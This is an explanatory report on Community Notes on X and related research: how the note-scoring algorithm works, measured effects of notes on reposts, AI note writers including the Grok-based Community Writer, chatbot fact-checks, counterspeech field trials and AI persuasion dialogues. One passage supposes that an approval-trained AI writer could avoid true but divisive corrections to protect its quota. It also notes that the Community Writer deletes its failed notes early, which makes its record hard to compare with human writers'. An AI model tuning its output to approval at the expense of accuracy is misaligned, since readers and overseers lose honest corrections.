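Here μ is the baseline for all ratings, and g is how generous this rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint, v, is a number the algorithm infers from their earlier ratings. How strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale is s. The note's helpfulness score, h, is the approval that viewpoints can't explain. X displays the note if h reaches about 0.40. Raters never state their politics, but Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that v closely tracks ideology, with negative values on the left.

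Suppose μ is 0.2, and two notes are each rated by 90 people with a viewpoint of −1 and ten with a viewpoint of +1. All the raters are equally generous, so g is 0. The group of 90 finds the first note helpful, and the other ten reject it. The equation fits these ratings with a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.3, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. Three-quarters of each group find the second note helpful, and the rest reject it. This note has a slant of 0 and a score of 0.55, so X displays it with only 75% approval.

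The algorithm also pulls every note's helpfulness score toward zero, and the pull weakens as the note gets more ratings. If the pull had the weight of five ratings, a note with an underlying score of 0.6 would score 0.3 after five ratings and reach 0.40 only after ten. A good note will stay hidden if few people rate it, which matters for AI writers because their notes often arrive late.

### What happens to a post after a note appears

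X ran its own randomized test when it launched the program. Users who could see a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post. The data are not public, so outside researchers have had to rely on quasi-experiments that compare posts with visible notes to posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, followed 40,078 such posts in the spring of 2023. About one in six received a visible note. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without visible notes. They chose the weights so that its reposts, likes, replies and views matched those of the real post until the note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect as the gap between the real post and its control afterwards. As a check, they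 pretended each note had appeared an hour early and found no effect during that hour.

*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared 575 posts whose notes scored just above the display threshold with 711 whose notes scored just below it. The largest study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), matched posts on post and author characteristics.

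| Study | Posts from | Reposts after the note | Total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | March–June 2023 | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022–December 2023 | −49.1% | −16.3% |
| Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues | October 2022–June 2024 | −61.2% | −14.9% |

(Slaughter and colleagues corrected their paper in March 2026. The first version gave 45.7% and 11.4%, so the correction made little difference.)

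These reductions are larger than the one in X's own test, as expected when posts spread from person to person. If every reader becomes 30% less likely to repost, direct reposts fall by 30%, but reposts of those reposts fall by 51%, because both people in the chain have to pass the post on. Consistent with this, Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened chains of reposts by more than the overall fall in reposts would explain. In the study by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, the effect grew from 36% in the first hour to 67% in the twelfth. Renault and colleagues say that X did not automatically show noted posts to fewer people, so they attribute the fall to readers' choices.

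An alternative explanation is that something else, such as a news report debunking the claim, might lead raters to approve the note and readers to stop sharing the post at the same time. The three methods can't fully exclude this. But the posts behaved alike until the notes appeared, and comparing notes on either side of the threshold makes it unlikely that the posts differed greatly in how obviously false they were.

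Notes also lead authors to delete posts. Just above the threshold, 15.8% of posts later disappeared, compared with 8.6% just below it. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimate that a note raises the odds of deletion by 94%, which is close to the increase these percentages imply. The University of Rochester describes a study in which authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with publicly visible notes than posts whose notes only contributors could see. Verified users deleted especially quickly, which suggests they were protecting their reputations. Renault and colleagues could not retrieve the repost histories of deleted posts, so their estimate leaves out any sharing the deletions prevented.

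Corrected authors don't seem to become more careful, but Chuai and colleagues found that these authors' new posts got fewer replies from other users, mainly in the first week. The effect on reposts was less clear.

### Notes that miss most of the audience

A note can't prevent reposts that have already happened. If *a* is the share of a post's reposts that would have come after the note, and *e* is the reduction among those, then

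reduction in total reposts = a × e

Renault and colleagues found that notes took an average of 15.5 hours to appear, by which time a typical post had gained almost 80% of its reposts. A note reduces the remaining fifth by 46.1%, which is about 9% of the total (0.2 × 46.1%).

The measured reductions are somewhat larger because notes appear sooner on posts that attract more attention. The 11.6% figure implies that about a quarter of reposts were still to come when the note appeared, and the 16.3% figure implies a third. The 14.9% that Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues report is an average across posts, so an obscure post counts as much as a viral one. In their model, noted posts received an average of 1,792 reposts instead of 2,222, and this 19% reduction better measures how much sharing the notes prevented.

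The same researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Notes that appeared after more than a day made no detectable difference. The median delay was 18.1 hours, but an average post with a note took just over six hours to gain half of the reposts it received in its first 36 hours.

An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), is often cited as evidence that the program as a whole failed. The researchers examined what happened when X made notes visible to everyone in the United States, then worldwide. They found no convincing evidence that engagement with misleading posts fell, and suggest that the notes came too late. After the American roll-out, noted posts lost 35.5% of their retweets relative to the comparison group. But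 posts that contributors had marked as not misleading, which carried no visible notes, diverged from that group even more, so the researchers did not attribute the drop to the notes.

This result doesn't conflict with the later ones. The researchers had only each post's final totals, so they could not see what changed when the note appeared. Judging from the margin of error on the American estimate, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in total retweets only if the fall was about 36% or more. The later studies estimated a fall of between 12% and 19%. These figures exclude misleading posts that never receive a visible note, and raters approved only 11.3% of the notes that Renault and colleagues examined.

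### Admitting AI writers

Language models might solve the problem of slow and scarce notes. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI writers that propose notes. Miller, Baxter and four colleagues, all employees of SpaceXAI, the company that operates X, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They note that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar programs, and that Meta dropped professional fact-checkers in the United States when it did.

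A new AI writer first submits practice notes that no one rates. It can start publishing once its latest 50 notes pass three automatic checks:

- At least 95% of the notes have links that lead to working pages.
- A classifier finds no abuse in at least 98% of them.
- A second classifier predicts from their wording that enough of them address the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

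None of these checks establishes whether a note is true or whether its link supports it. Raters judge that, and writers whose notes they find helpful can write more each day. A writer's hit rate is the number of its notes that raters find helpful minus the number they reject, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject at least eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, its limit falls to about five a day or fewer.

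Under the published quota formula, an AI writer with the same record as human writers could propose only about five notes a day. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, raters approve 10.4% and reject 9.0%, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%.

X also controls which posts the writers see. The smallest feed contains posts for which several users have requested a note, while the largest includes any post with a signal such as someone asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. Writers have to earn access to the larger feeds, where posts appear earlier. The median post was about ten hours old when it entered the smallest feed and three hours old when it entered the largest.

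### Better ratings, fewer notes displayed

Li and Bakker built an AI writer that searched the web and X, decided whether the evidence justified a note and discarded weak drafts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
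| Displayed on the post | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average helpfulness score, all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score, only raters who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The AI notes' advantage in ratings was much smaller on the right than among other raters, although the paper presents it as holding across the political spectrum. In the model that sorts raters into three groups, neutral raters scored the AI notes 0.098 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, raters on the left 0.095 higher, and raters on the right only 0.012 higher. An algorithm that requires agreement between the two sides will give limited weight to approval that comes mostly from the left and center.

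Li and Bakker attribute the AI notes' lower display rate to timing. Their AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and the later notes had less time to collect ratings. They found no sign that AI notes received fewer ratings when the two kinds were written at about the same time. This makes their explanation plausible, but they did not show that earlier AI notes would have been displayed more often than human ones. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have qualified for display, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

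The AI's advantage also varied by subject. It was large on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

### One writer, half the notes

In June 2026, X's own Community Writer, an AI that runs on two versions of Grok, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes. Its notes received 55% of all views of displayed notes. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer came first 60% of the time.

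The Community Writer reached this scale partly by predicting which notes raters would approve. One model estimates whether a note on a given post is likely to be displayed. SpaceXAI trained one version of Grok on notes that people had found helpful, and another model discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. Once a note is public, the software checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings. Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, and the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings. But it also means that the Community Writer's record of rejected notes can't be compared directly with that of people who leave their rejected notes up.

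Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had received only AI notes and 30% only human ones. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if the Community Writer still produced 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, all other writers produced 48% of 1.86 times the earlier total, or about 89% of what people alone had produced a year before. Since some of those notes came from other AI writers, the number of displayed human notes probably fell by more than a tenth. Some volunteers may have stopped writing notes that an AI would write first.

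Raters are now the scarcer resource. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X displays it, and 54% of undecided notes had fewer. Too few volunteers also took part in X's "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The revisions improved the notes, most of all when someone challenged the draft's main claim, but X displayed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone.

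### Approval, accuracy and sharing

Ratings measure whether people who usually disagree approve of a note, not whether it is accurate or whether anyone shares the post less. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it was published in 2024, before AI writers arrived. Training an AI writer on approval could also lead it to avoid true but divisive corrections, because each failed note lowers its quota. De and colleagues cite evidence that notes were already more common on topics that are easy to check.

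Neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues measured reposts. The three studies that did collected their data by June 2024, more than a year before the first AI writer, so applying their results to AI notes assumes that readers respond to these notes in the same way. Under that assumption, the main benefit of AI writers would be speed. If notes appeared when half of a post's reposts were still to come, a 46.1% reduction would remove 23% of the total, twice as much as in 2023. This figure is only a calculation, because Miller and colleagues do not report how long after a post their notes appear. A model can write a note within minutes, but ten people still have to rate it before it can appear.

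X could easily run a direct test by hiding approved AI notes from a random share of users and comparing how often the two groups repost the corrected posts, as it did with human notes when the program began.

### Asking the chatbot

Users can tag Grok or Perplexity, a rival AI service, under a post and get a public answer without waiting for a note. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months of answering on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests in English to the two bots between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with them. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated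 Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

Because users ask Grok for its fact-checks, the replies avoid the irritation and embarrassment that an uninvited correction may cause. But the person asking isn't necessarily the one who needs correcting, and few others see the reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to respond, but the median reply had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. By contrast, Slaughter and colleagues' original figures imply that the average post with a note gained about a million more views in the two days after the note appeared. A few viral posts raise that average, but the difference in reach is still very large.

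Users asked Grok about 69,157 different posts, only 4.9% of which ever received a proposed note. Among posts that users asked Grok to verify, 2.2% received a note that X displayed. When X did display a note, someone had already asked Grok about the post in 85.7% of cases. Verification requests came a median of six hours after the post, compared with 21 hours for the first displayed note. Grok's answer was therefore often the only correction available on X apart from other users' replies.

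In that period, the number of questions to Grok did not predict whether a post would receive a displayed note. Bobek and colleagues suggested using such questions to direct contributors' attention, and X now uses them this way in its feeds for AI writers. A question to Grok can therefore help produce a note that all readers see.

### What the answers do to beliefs

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas users on X choose both the question and the bot, so the experiment can't show how much a typical request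 changes anyone's mind. The researchers also didn't measure sharing on X.

The partisan split may depend on what people already think of Grok. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports an experiment on trust in headlines, in which chatbots lowered trust in false headlines equally well whether or not participants thought the bot shared their politics. But wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust in news.

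That makes accuracy doubly important. Suppose a correct answer moves someone's belief ten points toward the truth and a wrong one moves it ten points away. A bot that is right 90% of the time would then move beliefs an average of eight points toward the truth, while one that is right 60% of the time would move them only two. If wrong answers persuade people less than correct ones, errors reduce the average gain by less.

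### Errors, and control of the model

On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated, Grok's public replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so some of the bots' disagreement with them reflects hard cases and differences of judgment. On posts that both bots rated, they agreed with each other 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

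The versions of Grok that researchers queried through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another. The mistakes on X therefore reflected the company's choices about which version to deploy and how, as well as the limits of language models at the time. These results date from 2025, and newer models should do better on claims with a clear factual record.

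Breaking news is harder to fact-check because reliable sources may not exist when users ask. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties during the fighting that June, when X users were sharing AI-generated footage of strikes and old video from other wars. Fast answers are most valuable during such events, but they are also most likely to be wrong then. A note would usually appear later, but its writer and raters would have more evidence.

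The two systems also differ in whether people can block a bad correction before it appears. Nobody has to approve a Grok reply, so a change to the model affects every answer at once. An AI-written note has to satisfy raters with differing views, and X publishes the scoring algorithm, the ratings and the Community Writer's code. If SpaceXAI gave the Community Writer a political slant, raters with opposing views could keep its slanted notes hidden.

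Raters have less power over notes that the AI never writes, since they can't approve a missing note. If a model consistently missed one kind of falsehood, there would be little sign of it in the ratings. Human contributors can fill such gaps, as they do on the 30% of corrected posts for which no AI proposed a note. But that depends on people continuing to write notes when AI already writes more than half of those that readers see.

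## Effect sizes, backfire and duration compared

Field trials of automated interventions have mostly found small effects, and most stopped measuring within a month. The table compares the main randomized trials. Effects are relative to no intervention, in each trial's own unit and, where the published figures allow, in standard deviations (SD).

| Trial | Platform and date | Sample | Mechanism | Main effect | Effect last seen | Followed for |
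|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | Twitter, 2015 | 242 users | Disapproval from a white account with many followers | −0.26 slurs a day in week 1 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Siegel and Badaan | Twitter, 2018 | 957 users | Disapproval citing religious authority | −6.4 anti-Shia tweets in days 15–30 | Day 30 | 30 days |
| Jahani and colleagues | X, 2023–24 | 73,136 users | Celebrity video | −2.5% hate posts | End of 20-week campaign | 4 more months |
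| Hangartner and colleagues | Twitter, 2020–21 | 1,350 users | Empathy | +8.4 points in deletions (0.21 SD) | Week 4 | 4 weeks |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Twitter, 2021–22 | 2,102 users | Empathy | +3.6 points in deletions (0.14 SD) | Week 4 | 4 weeks |
| Hemphill and colleagues | Reddit, 2019–20 | 26,298 users | Calls for civility | No significant change in repeat insults (under 0.01 SD) | None | 1 week |
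| Yildirim and colleagues | Twitter, 2020 | 4,327 users | Warning of suspension | −0.7 points in share of hateful tweets (0.09 SD) | Week 1 | 1 month |
| Ferrali and Larreguy | Twitter, 2023 | 391 harassers | Threat to report | No significant change in harassment | None | About 6 weeks |
| Mosleh and colleagues | Twitter, 2020 | 2,000 users | Public correction | About −1% in quality of retweeted news (harm) | 24 hours | 24 hours |
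| Pennycook and colleagues | Twitter, published 2021 | 5,379 users | Private question about accuracy | +2.1% in quality of shared news | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Lin and colleagues | Facebook, 2023 | 33 million users | Accuracy advertisements | −1.8% in chance of sharing misinformation (under 0.001 SD) | 1 hour | 3 weeks |
| Lin and colleagues | Twitter, 2021–22 | 75,763 users | Accuracy advertisements | −3.7% misinformation posts | End of campaigns | 8–22 days |
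| Katsaros and colleagues | Twitter, 2021 | 219,052 users | Pause before replying | −6.4% offensive replies (0.02 SD) | Week 6, prompts still on | 6 weeks |
| Matias | Reddit, 2016 | 2,190 discussions | Posted rules | +8 points in newcomer comments kept (about 0.16 SD) | Same discussion | Same discussion |
| Bär and colleagues | X, 2024 | 2,664 users | Scripted warning | −1.03 hateful posts (−11%) | Week 2 | 2 weeks |
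| Bär and colleagues | X, 2024 | Same trial | Model-written empathy | −2.9 points in deletions (0.13 SD, harm) | Week 2 | 2 weeks |
| Askari and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | 28,457 users | Friendly reply with news links | More news accounts followed or posts liked (under 0.1 SD) | Week 2 | 2 weeks |
| Podolak and colleagues | X, 2023 | 1,482 posts | Model-written factual reply | −23% likes per view on some posts | About 1 week | About 1 week |

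Among trials that randomized users, the significant benefits shrink as samples grow: 0.21 SD with 1,350 users, 0.14 with 2,102, 0.09 with 4,327, 0.02 with 219,052 and less than 0.001 with 33 million. One reason is that only large effects reach significance in a small trial. The largest trials also used gentler interventions on less abusive people. Even without an accuracy prompt, only about two in a thousand Facebook users would have shared misinformation in the hour measured, so preventing all of it would have been an effect of just 0.05 SD. For outcomes this rare, the relative change is more informative than the effect in SD.

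### Effects that faded and effects nobody followed

To show that an effect faded, a trial has to measure it early and late and find a clear difference. Munger's trial comes closest, since most of the reduction occurred in the first week and he could detect none after two months. Yildirim and colleagues found an effect over one week but not over a month, and their monthly estimate was too imprecise to rule out a lasting one. The three-week estimate from Facebook is also too imprecise to rule this out.

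In other trials, measurement ended while the effect was still present. Siegel and Badaan still found an effect at 30 days. The experiments on public corrections and private accuracy questions covered only 24 hours, so it is unclear whether the harm from the corrections or the benefit from the questions lasted longer than a day. Twitter's pause prompts and the accuracy ads on Twitter ran for as long as the researchers measured, so it is also unclear what users do once the reminders stop. Jahani and colleagues followed users for four more months but did not compare the treatment and control groups over that period.

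Deletions are weak evidence of how long a reply's effect lasts. A deleted tweet stays deleted, so its absence after four weeks doesn't show that the reply still influences its author. Monthly totals also leave the duration unclear. Hangartner and colleagues estimated that empathy-based replies led to 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets per user over four weeks, but the whole reduction could have come in the first few days.

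### What the trials could detect

If Hangartner and colleagues had divided their 1,350 users into four equal groups, each would have had about 338. By the power formula given earlier, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power would be √(15.7/338), or about 0.22 SD. If earlier behavior explained half of the variation between users, the smallest detectable effect would fall to 0.15 SD.

The groups were unequal, with 538 users in the control group and 259 in the empathy group, but accounting for this changes the unadjusted figure only to 0.21. The published standard error for later xenophobic tweets, 0.054 SD, already reflects the researchers' adjustments, and multiplying it by 2.80 also gives 0.15 SD. The reported reduction, 0.10 SD, is below all of these thresholds. If that is the true effect, a trial like theirs would produce a significant result only about 46% of the time.

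Low power also exaggerates the results that do reach significance. In this trial, an estimate had to be at least 1.96 × 0.054, or about 0.11 SD, to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about 15% of such trials would still produce a significant result, because chance had pushed their estimates upward. Those estimates would average about 0.13 SD, more than two and a half times the true effect.

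The finding on deletions may be an example. The first empathy trial estimated an increase of 0.21 SD, with a standard error of 0.081, and the larger follow-up estimated 0.14 SD. If 0.14 SD is the true effect, trials as precise as the first would reach significance about 41% of the time, and their significant estimates would average 0.22 SD, very close to the first trial's estimate.

Without adjusting for earlier behavior, Siegel and Badaan's trial had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.31 SD, and Yildirim and colleagues' trial had the same power to detect about 0.12 SD in its comparison of all warned users with the control group. Among the trials of replies to abuse, only Hemphill and colleagues' was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 SD, and it found no effect on repeat insults.

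### Few studies to pool

In *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* (2022), Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues attempted a meta-analysis for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs. A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies to get a more precise estimate than any one of them can give. The team screened nearly 30,000 references, but only two studies qualified.

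One study tested a social media campaign in Indonesia, with hashtags such as "I Am Your Friend". In the other, researchers recruited 180 people in Germany to comment on a forum they had built, and varied whether hostile comments were deleted or answered. Neither study tested a reply to someone who had just posted hate on a live platform. Munger's trial and Siegel and Badaan's had both appeared by the time the search period ended in December 2020, but neither was included.

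Windisch and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.134 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.321 to −0.054. The second minus sign is probably a misprint, because an interval of this kind should be centered on the estimate, and this one would be if its upper limit were +0.054. The data would then be compatible with no effect, which fits the review's conclusion that the evidence is insufficient. The reviewers rated the Indonesian study at high risk of bias from selective reporting.

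More recent reviews organize the evidence without averaging the results. The Dangerous Speech Project (2024) compiled an annotated bibliography on whether counterspeech works and noted that platform executives had promoted counterspeech without citing any basis. Schirch and colleagues (2025) sorted studies by type of response.

Neither of the two empathy trials on Twitter found a significant fall in later xenophobic posting. Pooling their estimates of 0.10 and 0.084 SD, weighted by precision, gives a significant reduction of 0.09 SD (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.17). But the first estimate is for the number of xenophobic tweets, while the second is for their share of all tweets, on which the first trial found no significant effect. Pooling the most favorable outcome from each trial could make many ineffective messages appear to work.

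### Which backfires count

Three trials in the table found significant harm compared with no intervention across their whole samples. Public corrections lowered the quality of what users retweeted, public replies to harassers reduced engagement with the victims' posts, and empathetic messages written by a model reduced deletions, though the last result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. All three effects were small, and no later trial in the table was an attempt to replicate the first two.

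Other reported harms appear only when researchers compare one message with another. Bär and colleagues found more hateful posts after model-written warnings than after scripted ones, but no significant increase over the control group. Such comparisons can make a message look harmful when it may have helped. In the second empathy trial, tweets answered with a request to imagine the victim's feelings received somewhat more retweets than tweets answered with plain disapproval (p = 0.09). But control-group tweets averaged 0.28 retweets, compared with 0.14 for the three kinds of empathetic reply combined and 0.10 for disapproval.

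The remaining cases come from subgroups:

- Munger's replies from a black account with few followers increased slurs among users who showed their name or face.
- A message without any shared identity increased anti-Shia tweets for a day among users with many friends who posted such content.
- Calls for civility on Reddit were followed by more insults from people with few earlier ones, in an analysis that covered only users who insulted someone again.
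- Empathetic replies raised toxicity among X Premium subscribers relative to their effect on other users, whether a person had scripted them (p = 0.049) or a model had written them (p = 0.024).

The Premium result compares the reply's effect on subscribers with its effect on everyone else, so it could reflect a smaller benefit for subscribers rather than backfire among them. Chance is also a serious concern in subgroup analyses, since Siegel and Badaan's alone contain 180 estimates.

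### Paid to follow the other side

A widely cited claim of backfire comes from a trial about political opinions. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested whether people become more moderate when they see posts from the other party. In October 2017, they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without telling them what it would post.

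The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the opposing political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about these messages. Before and after the month, they rated their agreement with ten policy statements. The researchers combined these ratings into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The final analysis covered 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans.

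Republicans assigned to the liberal bot became 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative than Republicans in the control group (p = 0.008). Democrats assigned to the conservative bot became 0.02 points more liberal, which was not significant. Bail and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that conservatives would be more prone to backfire, and they ran a separate experiment for each party, so the Republican result is stronger evidence than a subgroup result found afterwards would be. The evidence that the two parties' shifts differed is weaker, since the published figures imply a p-value of about 0.05 for that difference.

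The paper also reports larger shifts among Republicans who paid more attention to the bot, at 0.19 points for those who followed it throughout the month and 0.60 for the 53 who answered every question correctly. The larger figures mostly reflect the method of calculation rather than greater harm from more exposure. For each estimate, the researchers attributed roughly the same 0.12-point difference to a smaller group, just as dividing by the share of Nigerian users who saw the celebrity video gave a larger effect. Of the 316 Republicans assigned to the bot, 181 followed it throughout, and 0.12 divided by 181/316 is about 0.21, close to the published 0.19. The 0.60 estimate is right only if the bot had no effect on the other 263.

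Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from party elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. The trial measured the shift with a survey at the end of the month, so it does not show whether people behaved differently on Twitter or kept their new opinions.

Later work has mostly not found the same hardening of views. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party and had no detectable effect on their political opinions. This doesn't refute the Twitter result, because news outlets may provoke less resistance than politicians do. Facebook's algorithm was also less likely to show people posts from outlets they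 disagreed with, even after they subscribed. But together the two trials give little support to a general rule that exposure to opposing views backfires.

### Why successive trials disagree

Three trials tested empathetic replies written by people, with the later two building on the first. The estimated effect on deletions was +8.4 percentage points in 2020–21, +3.6 in 2021–22 and −2.6 in 2024. Chance could easily explain the gap between the first two estimates (p = 0.16), but it is a poor explanation for the gap between the last two, which is 3.4 times its standard error.

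The wording probably doesn't explain the difference between the trials, since Bär and colleagues modeled their scripts on the 2020–21 messages. The users differed more. About a fifth of users in the 2020–21 trial deleted their tweets, compared with 5.1% of the control group in 2021–22 and 7.1% in 2024. Part of this gap arises because the 2020–21 analysis included the 5.5% of users who had deleted their tweet before the reply was due, whereas Gennaro and colleagues excluded such users. The rest suggests that the first trial reached people who were more likely to regret what they had written. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, too late to explain the drop from 2020–21 to 2021–22.

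Twitter seems to have become more tolerant of hateful accounts. In 2020–21, 14.6% of users in the trial went private or were suspended within four weeks. The figure fell to 10.9% in 2021–22 and 3.6% in 2024. The 2024 trial followed users for only two weeks, but doubling its figure still leaves a clear decline. This fits Bär and colleagues' suggestion that users had less to fear from posting hate.

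Users had less reason to worry about punishment in 2024, but that doesn't explain why an appeal to empathy, which contains no threat, would become counterproductive, or why warnings seemed to work that year after having no consistent effect in 2020–21. The warnings did differ, since the earlier ones mentioned friends and family and the later ones mentioned jobs. But each trial tested several messages on several outcomes, so a different message could also come out ahead by chance.

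### Running the trials again

Telling these explanations apart would require new trials that change one thing at a time, and such trials have become harder to run. Askari and colleagues finished collecting data in February 2023 using Twitter's programming interfaces, which let outside software read and post tweets. Later that year, Twitter ended the free access that academic researchers had relied on.

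Bär and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders could still run a trial on X, but they collected at most the 100 most recent posts per user from the two weeks after the reply. For anyone who wrote more than 100, the data leave out the earliest days, when a reply would probably have had the most influence.

Outside researchers have limited data on closed platforms. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that outsiders also can't change how the system works and don't know how the company's algorithms produce the results, and that joint experiments with companies are rare.

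Open platforms such as Bluesky remove some of these obstacles. Its shared protocol handles accounts and data, and outsiders can build their own apps, feeds and moderation services on it. A researcher could add Twitter's pause prompt to an app, show it to a random half of the app's users and track what both groups post, without needing Bluesky to run the trial. Researchers have already used this openness to test alternative feeds during major political events, as well as modified apps meant to reduce emotional manipulation.

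People would still have to choose the researcher's app, and those who do may not be the ones who abuse others. Trials of public replies avoid this problem because they need only ordinary accounts and public data. But a two-group trial with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.1 SD would need about 3,140 users who had posted hate, and finding that many on a smaller network may take a long time. Bluesky's users also differ from X's, so if a message that worked on Twitter failed on Bluesky, the cause could again be the users, the platform or chance.

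## Conversations with AI that change beliefs

The largest effects of AI persuasion come from experiments with recruited participants, not from live platforms. In these experiments, people talk with a language model for several minutes about something they already believe, and many end up less sure of it. Participants give their reasons and the model can answer them, whereas a model-written reply to a hateful post is a single message.

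### Arguing with believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Psychologists had mostly explained such beliefs as meeting a need, such as for certainty or control, which implies that facts should make little difference. But the researchers suspected that earlier corrections had been too generic, since believers often know a lot about their theory and two people may believe the same one for different reasons.

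GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded people who rated it below 50. They randomly assigned the rest to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model, which had instructions to "very effectively persuade" believers to abandon the theory. The conversations had three rounds and averaged 8.4 minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

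Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Each treated group's belief fell by about 20% from its initial level. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not changed significantly. If the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original beliefs, the reduction would still be 12.7 points.

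The journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. With the corrections, the main sample falls from 2,190 to 2,044 people, but the reduction in belief is still about 20% and still present after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

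The original effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations (SD), far larger than any in the field trials. Part of that gap arises because excluding everyone with a rating below 50 left participants with similar ratings, so the SD was only about 15 points. In a population with an SD of 30 points, a fall of 16.8 points would be 0.56 SD.

### Prejudice, elections and breaking news

Later experiments targeted beliefs that seemed harder to change. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), published by the ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, covers 1,224 adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief more than either an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Participants who began with unfavorable views of Jews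 also came to see them more favorably.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One version of the AI conversation gave participants information tailored to their claims, and another also appealed to their values. Both reduced belief compared with an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and the two did not differ significantly.

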